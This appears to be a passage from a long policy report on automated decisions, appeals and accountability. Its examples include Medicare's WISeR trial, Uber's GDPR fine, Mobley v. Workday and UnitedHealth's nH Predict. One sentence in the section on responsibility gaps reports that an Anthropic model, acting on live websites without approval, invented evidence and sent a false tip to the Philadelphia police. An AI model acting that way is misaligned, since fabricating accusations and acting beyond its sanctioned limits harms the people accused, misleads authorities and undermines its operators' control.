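An organisation can learn much more by rechecking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. In the example, suppose auditors recheck 200 of the 900 and find that 30 were wrong. The error rate among the 900 is then about 15%, give or take 5 percentage points. Adding the 80 successful appeals gives an error rate of roughly 17% to 26% for all 1,000 refusals, compared with 8% to 98% from the appeals alone.

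An audit can use the same sample size even as the number of decisions grows. About 3.6 million Medicare Advantage refusals went unappealed in 2024. Auditors could estimate their error rate to within about 3 percentage points from a random sample of 1,000, if they had enough evidence beyond the insurer's own file to judge each case correctly.

Medicare already publishes an annual estimate of improper payments, but it does not cover treatment wrongly refused. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* reports that an estimated 7.3% of traditional Medicare payments in 2026 did not meet the program's requirements, sometimes only because paperwork was missing. A government that measures only improper payments will tend to see stricter refusals as an improvement.

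Audits should cover approvals as well as denials, because appeal records almost never reveal mistaken approvals. Patients, for example, don't appeal when an insurer pays for treatment they didn't need. Social media is a partial exception, because people who report a post can contest a decision to leave it up. In cases where it could review the content, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63% of decisions to leave a post up and 52% of decisions to remove one.

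### Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorisation for only a short list of services. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes the trial in *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctors in these states now need approval for more than a dozen further procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain, and private companies use AI to help review the requests.

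Under the programme's rules, a clinician must review every refusal, so only approvals can be fully automated. The Texas contractor says it uses AI only to automate approvals, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme. The Ohio contractor told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready, according to records obtained by the digital rights group EFF.

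The rule specifies who must sign, but a clinician could still sign without reviewing the case closely. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* fear that clinicians with heavy workloads will defer to the AI. To judge whether the review matters, we would need to know how long clinicians spend on each case and how often they reject the AI's recommendation.

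The contractors also have a financial reason to refuse, because they earn a share of the money Medicare saves. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, so appeals are a check on them, but probably a weak one. If patients appealed as rarely as they do in Medicare Advantage, a contractor would lose its payment for at most 12 of every 100 refusals. Poor scores for speed and accuracy reduce payment rates by only 5–10%, according to EFF.

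Patients can't contest a refusal they haven't been told about, and some contractors sent decision letters late or not at all. In February, CMS found that 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the contractor was supposed to answer within three. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the Arizona contractor had sent no letters, and that CMS received complaints about blank or incomplete ones in Washington. The New Jersey and Arizona contractors largely blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems.

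Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them refused more than it approved. This high refusal rate doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, because the programme targets procedures that CMS thinks doctors overuse.

Researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Use of the steroid injections fell by 15.0%, and use of the other targeted services fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). This is fairly good evidence that WISeR reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. A random audit of refusals could help show which, though it would miss patients whose doctors never requested approval.

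### Whether appeals can replace review beforehand

The share of wrongful refusals corrected on appeal is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, multiplied by the share of those who win. The reviewer in the earlier cost example caught 60% of errors before they took effect. Medicare Advantage appeals reversed about 9% of all refusals, so they could match that rate only if no more than about 15% of all refusals were wrong.

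Even a successful appeal can take months. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a dispute. A photographer who complained in December 2025 about the removal of an artistic nude got it back in March 2026. Most people can accept that delay for a photograph, but not for a post about a January election, which would return only after the vote.

Delay matters much more in medicine. Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that WISeR appeals can take weeks, and the patients waiting include people with severe incontinence. Patients and their doctors also have to do the work of appealing, while the organisation that made the mistake keeps most of the savings from not checking.

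But review beforehand causes delays too, even when a clinician must check every refusal, as WISeR requires. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks took four to eight weeks under the programme, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care*. The figures come from a report by a senator who opposes the programme, but they are consistent with CMS's complaints about backlogs.

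Insurers could avoid much of this by letting software approve requests immediately and having clinicians review only the proposed refusals, before they take effect. In Medicare Advantage, clinicians would have reviewed about 8% of requests in 2024. Some patients would get treatment they didn't need, but random audits could show how often. The patients who most needed treatment would not have to win an appeal to get it.

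The same arrangement is harder for social media, where leaving a post up can also hurt someone. If a platform waited for a person to confirm every removal, threats and scams would stay online in the meantime. Appeals are a more reasonable substitute there, at least for single posts that the platform can easily restore. The case for having a person check first is stronger for account suspensions, which can cut off someone's income and are far less common than post removals.

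## Who is held responsible for an automated decision

A successful appeal can reverse a decision without settling who was to blame for it. Two well-known accounts describe how automation can leave nobody properly held responsible for a harm.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper. People normally blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could have foreseen it and had some control over it. A mechanic who fits the wrong brakes meets both conditions. But a machine that learns can change its own rules while it is in use, so its programmer may not be able to predict what it will do and its operator may not be able to stop it. Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of their actions.

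The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned that the wrong person would be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person takes the blame when a system they could barely control fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised for. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

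A recruiter who clicks through hundreds of software-generated rejections could end up in a similar position. But blame can also move from people to software. Judges in Kentucky may have granted more lenient bail partly because an official recommendation protected them from blame if a release went wrong.

### Liability without blame

The usual reply to Matthias is that an organisation can be liable for harm that nobody foresaw. An employer generally has to pay when an employee's careless driving at work causes harm, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, applies similar reasoning to hiring software. Responsibility stays with the people and institutions that set the thresholds, supplied the data, bought the system and benefited from it, because software can't bear responsibility.

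This settles who should pay, but not Matthias's question of whether anyone deserves blame. Someone who has lost her income may care more about the payment.

Few of the best-documented failures fit Matthias's description. Before Robodebt began, officials warned that income averaging would need a change in the law. The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police fits it more closely, because nobody told the model to invent evidence or thought to forbid it. But Anthropic had full control over the decision to let the model act on live websites without approval.

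A Canadian tribunal dealt with a simple case in 2024. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could book a flight and claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada refused the refund. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

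The tribunal rejected that argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. He did not have to show how the chatbot made the mistake. The ruling is a fairly weak precedent, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot's role was also limited to giving bad advice, and the airline itself refused the refund.

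### Uber's automatic deactivations

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824.99 million for letting software cut drivers off from its platform between 2018 and 2022. The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through a human rights group. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam.

The authority relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions:

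- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

Uber's software monitored how people drove and how customers rated them. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement on the case by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud. It found the same when Uber temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers for low ratings. Suspected fraud included taking detours to inflate a fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for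 automating driver suspensions*. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how the system worked.

Uber disputes part of this, telling Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that the fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and all drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The Dutch authority has not published a total, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

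Uber stopped the practice before it was fined and has appealed, so the decision is not final. Big GDPR fines are often reduced or overturned. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced fines had been annulled or was still being contested.

The size of the fine is a poor guide to how much harm Uber did, because the authority based it on turnover. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion, and the legal maximum is 4%. The fine doesn't compensate the drivers, but a Swiss digital rights group is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation for them.

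On the authority's findings, there was no responsibility gap, because Uber had decided what would happen to a driver whose rating fell too low and could foresee the result. There was no moral crumple zone either, because no employee had approved the deactivations. The authority didn't need to prove that any particular driver was honest or had earned better ratings, because under Article 22 the breach was making the decision without a person.

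### When one company scores and another decides

Responsibility is harder to assign when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A woman who had been refused a loan complained about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. It also refused to disclose how it weighted her data, which it called a trade secret. The lender could not have explained the weighting, because SCHUFA had not shared it.

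In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection when one company produces the score and another decides whether to lend. They also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

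The court did not find that the woman's score was wrong. It left a German court to decide whether an exception applied, and it did not define how heavily a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. But the ruling makes it difficult for a credit agency to avoid the article by pointing to a bank clerk who confirms nearly every score. The UK's Information Commissioner reached a similar view of managers who barely glance at low-rated job applicants.

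Regulators have since taken action over other scores. PPC Land reports that Austria's authority ruled against automated credit-scoring indicators in September 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers.

### Mobley v. Workday

American courts face a similar split in hiring. Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday software and was rejected every time. According to the trade news site HR Dive, he inferred that the rejections were automated because they often came immediately or in the middle of the night. Mobley and three other applicants allege discrimination on grounds including race, age and disability. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

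On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin decided which of the applicants' newer claims could go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the ruling in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday argued that it could be liable under California's employment discrimination law only if its customers were. Lin disagreed, because the state's supreme court had held that an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in activities that the law regulates. The applicants' allegation that Workday had designed and run the tools from California was enough at this stage.

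Lin also let one applicant argue that the software used medical leave and similar signs as a proxy for illness. She dismissed another applicant's race claim, and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the applicants had added them without permission. She did not rule on whether either was true.

Discrimination law gives applicants a way around the responsibility gap. Several of the claims allege "disparate impact", meaning that a hiring practice screens out one group more than others without a good enough reason. Applicants don't have to prove that anyone intended or foresaw this.

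Workday's defence is that people at other companies make the decisions. In a filing on 10 November 2026 it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It asked Lin not to let the applicants sue on behalf of potentially millions of others, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. The case covers three features. One compares CVs with job adverts, another rates how well applications match a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for new openings. Workday says that two different companies built them and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It also says in the same filings that most customers have never used the CV comparison, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi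 ne peuvent*. Lin will hear arguments on the class action in March.

This defence could be right about only some employers, depending on whether their managers read the applications that the software ranks low. But differences between employers also help Workday, because people can sue together only if the same evidence can settle their claims. An applicant who never learns her score would find it very hard to sue alone.

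Evidence is already hard to get. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that in May a judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and legal privilege protected it. The applicants will have to show any discrimination without the company's own tests.

### nH Predict and the doctors who signed

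At UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, the company says that a doctor made every refusal. Patients allege that software really decided.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. His estate and other patients are suing over a program called nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing the patient with similar earlier ones.

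The patients allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment, and that employees had to follow them or risk losing their jobs. HEALTH CARE un-covered, which is critical of insurers, reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's estimate.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account. It describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care and says that the company's care coordinators (nurses, physiotherapists and similar staff) can approve treatment but can't refuse it. If they are unsure, they pass the case to a doctor, who reviews it individually. There are about 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these doctors. The company's position may have shifted, since the court recorded in 2025 that UnitedHealth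 denied any use of nH Predict. The company may have meant only that it did not use the program to decide coverage.

On paper, this arrangement protects patients, because nobody can refuse them care without a doctor's review. Neither side's account settles whether that review was more than nominal.

Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's insurance documents stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care. The case now depends on whether the company kept that promise, which the court has not decided. An insurer that had never promised human decisions might have avoided the contract claims.

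Tunheim also let the patients sue without first finishing Medicare's four-stage appeals process. The patients allege that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that came close to the final stage, so that none could reach a court. At this point in a case, a judge has to assume such allegations are true.

The 90% error rate that many reports quote for nH Predict comes from patients' allegation that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

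The patients may soon have better evidence. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it "to supplant physician decision-making", according to National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026). But in August, nearly three years after the case began, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence more than a year after the deadline, as the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows.

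Elish's theory might lead us to expect the doctors who signed the refusals to take the blame. So far the patients have sued the company instead, and the Uber, Workday and Air Canada cases are also against organisations. But court records are a poor place to look for moral crumple zones, because people usually sue whoever can afford to pay, and the records would not show an employee whom a company quietly disciplined. If the patients' allegations are true, staff at UnitedHealth could lose their jobs for departing from the software's estimates and still had to defend those estimates to families.

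### What the law requires in late 2026

| Rule | What it covers | Are unreviewed decisions allowed? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 of the GDPR | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Only under one of the three exceptions | In force, but the European Commission has proposed loosening it |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Usually, with safeguards and tighter limits for sensitive data | In force |
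| EU, AI Act | Listed high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment | The system must allow effective human oversight | Applies to these uses from 2 December 2027 |

In the UK, a company can now automate a significant decision because doing so serves its "legitimate interests", a ground not available in the EU. The company must tell people about automated decisions and let them contest the result and have a person review it. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in the UK.

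The UK approach depends heavily on people using their rights. In a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention. The right to a review doesn't protect a driver who doesn't know she can ask for one.

EU law may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations can automate decisions. The new text would make clear that a company can leave a decision to software even if a person could have made it. According to PPC Land, this was still a proposal in August 2026.

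The AI Act, by contrast, regulates the system even when a person makes the final decision. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and ignore or reverse the output. A law-firm summary in the National Law Review concludes that this oversight must be substantive, and that routinely approving a system's recommendations is also unlikely to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR.

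The AI Act's oversight duty was due to apply to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring in August 2026, but in June the European Parliament voted to postpone it to December 2027. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU rule on human involvement in these decisions, and it applies only when no person has a meaningful role in making them.

That limit gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, warn that people may lose the protection of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions once an organisation can point to some human involvement. Regulators can respond by looking at what the person does. In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch authority argued that reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when necessary. But outsiders seldom see how a company's reviewers spend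 their time, so this requirement is much harder to enforce than a rule that a reviewer must exist.

### Ben Green's case against mandatory oversight

The policy researcher Ben Green thinks the problem goes deeper than poor enforcement. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms used by governments. His argument runs roughly as follows:

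1. These policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably. They defer to bad advice, reject good advice and may add biases of their own.
3. Requiring oversight therefore doesn't make a flawed algorithm safe.
4. It does make the algorithm look safe, so agencies can adopt systems that they would otherwise struggle to justify.
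5. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

Wilson and colleagues quote Green's conclusion that the policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms".

The evidence for the fourth step is fairly good, because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that even an almost nominal human review removed most of their participants' objection to automation.

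The second step is too sweeping, because the best bail judges and the colorectal endoscopists did improve on the software. Oversight can work if the reviewer has useful information and enough skill to use it, but a law that only requires a reviewer doesn't ensure that the reviewer has either.

There is still a reasonable case for keeping the duty. A person can listen to an explanation that the software cannot record, such as why a driver took a long detour. Reviewing cases also takes time, which limits how many people an organisation can harm before someone notices. Review would have limited the harm in this way under Robodebt.

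The duty is also relatively easy to enforce when there is no reviewer at all. To fine Uber, the Dutch authority only had to establish that no person had been involved in the decisions. To fine it for inaccurate decisions, the authority would have had to reconstruct thousands of old trips and ratings. Similarly, the patients suing UnitedHealth can rely on a promise that clinicians would decide, without first proving how often nH Predict was wrong. Abolishing the duty before something better is in place would take away one of the few legal tools available to people affected by these systems.

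Green's argument is strongest against the view that the duty is sufficient. Article 22 would let an employer replace an accurate automated system with a less accurate one, as long as a manager considered each case properly.

### Proof before deployment, and liability afterwards

Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that any human oversight it proposes works, using evidence from tests. The public or its representatives could then review this evidence and reject the system.

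Parts of medicine already work in a similar way, as in the trial of the eye-screening software. A comparable test of Robodebt would probably have exposed the problem within days, because staff could have compared a few hundred averaged incomes with real payslips.

However, a small advance trial, such as Utah's prescription pilot, can miss rare harms, and the company may change the software afterwards. For decisions such as hiring, accuracy is difficult to prove at all, because the employer sees only how the people it hired perform.

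The other main proposal is to make the organisation that uses a system pay for the harm the system causes, whether or not anyone was careless. The organisation can then choose the cheapest effective safeguard, which might be a reviewer, a better algorithm or a more cautious threshold. With the eye-screening software, it is the developer that accepts liability.

Liability improves decisions only if the organisation expects to pay for most of its mistakes. In the earlier cost example, a reviewer who checked a system with a 20% error rate saved £120 per case and cost £37, for a net benefit of £83. Suppose the organisation bears only a share q of the losses from wrong decisions, because few people complain, but still pays the reviewer's full £5. Review then saves it money only if

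120q > 5 + 32q

which means that q must be above about 5.7%. If only one in 20 of the losses comes back to the organisation, it does better by dropping the review, even though people as a whole would be £83 per case worse off.

The arguments about class actions in the Workday and UnitedHealth cases matter because most applicants or patients probably won't sue if each has to do so alone. If they can sue as a group, the company may have to pay for harm to people who never complained. A regulator's fine can have a similar effect on the company, but it doesn't compensate the people who were harmed.

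People also need a realistic way to prove their case when the organisation holds nearly all the evidence. The EU planned an AI Liability Directive to help, but critics complained that it still left claimants with a heavy burden of proof. It also excluded many systems in which a person played a role, which Wilson and colleagues describe as an incentive to claim that a human was in the loop. The Commission dropped the directive in 2025.
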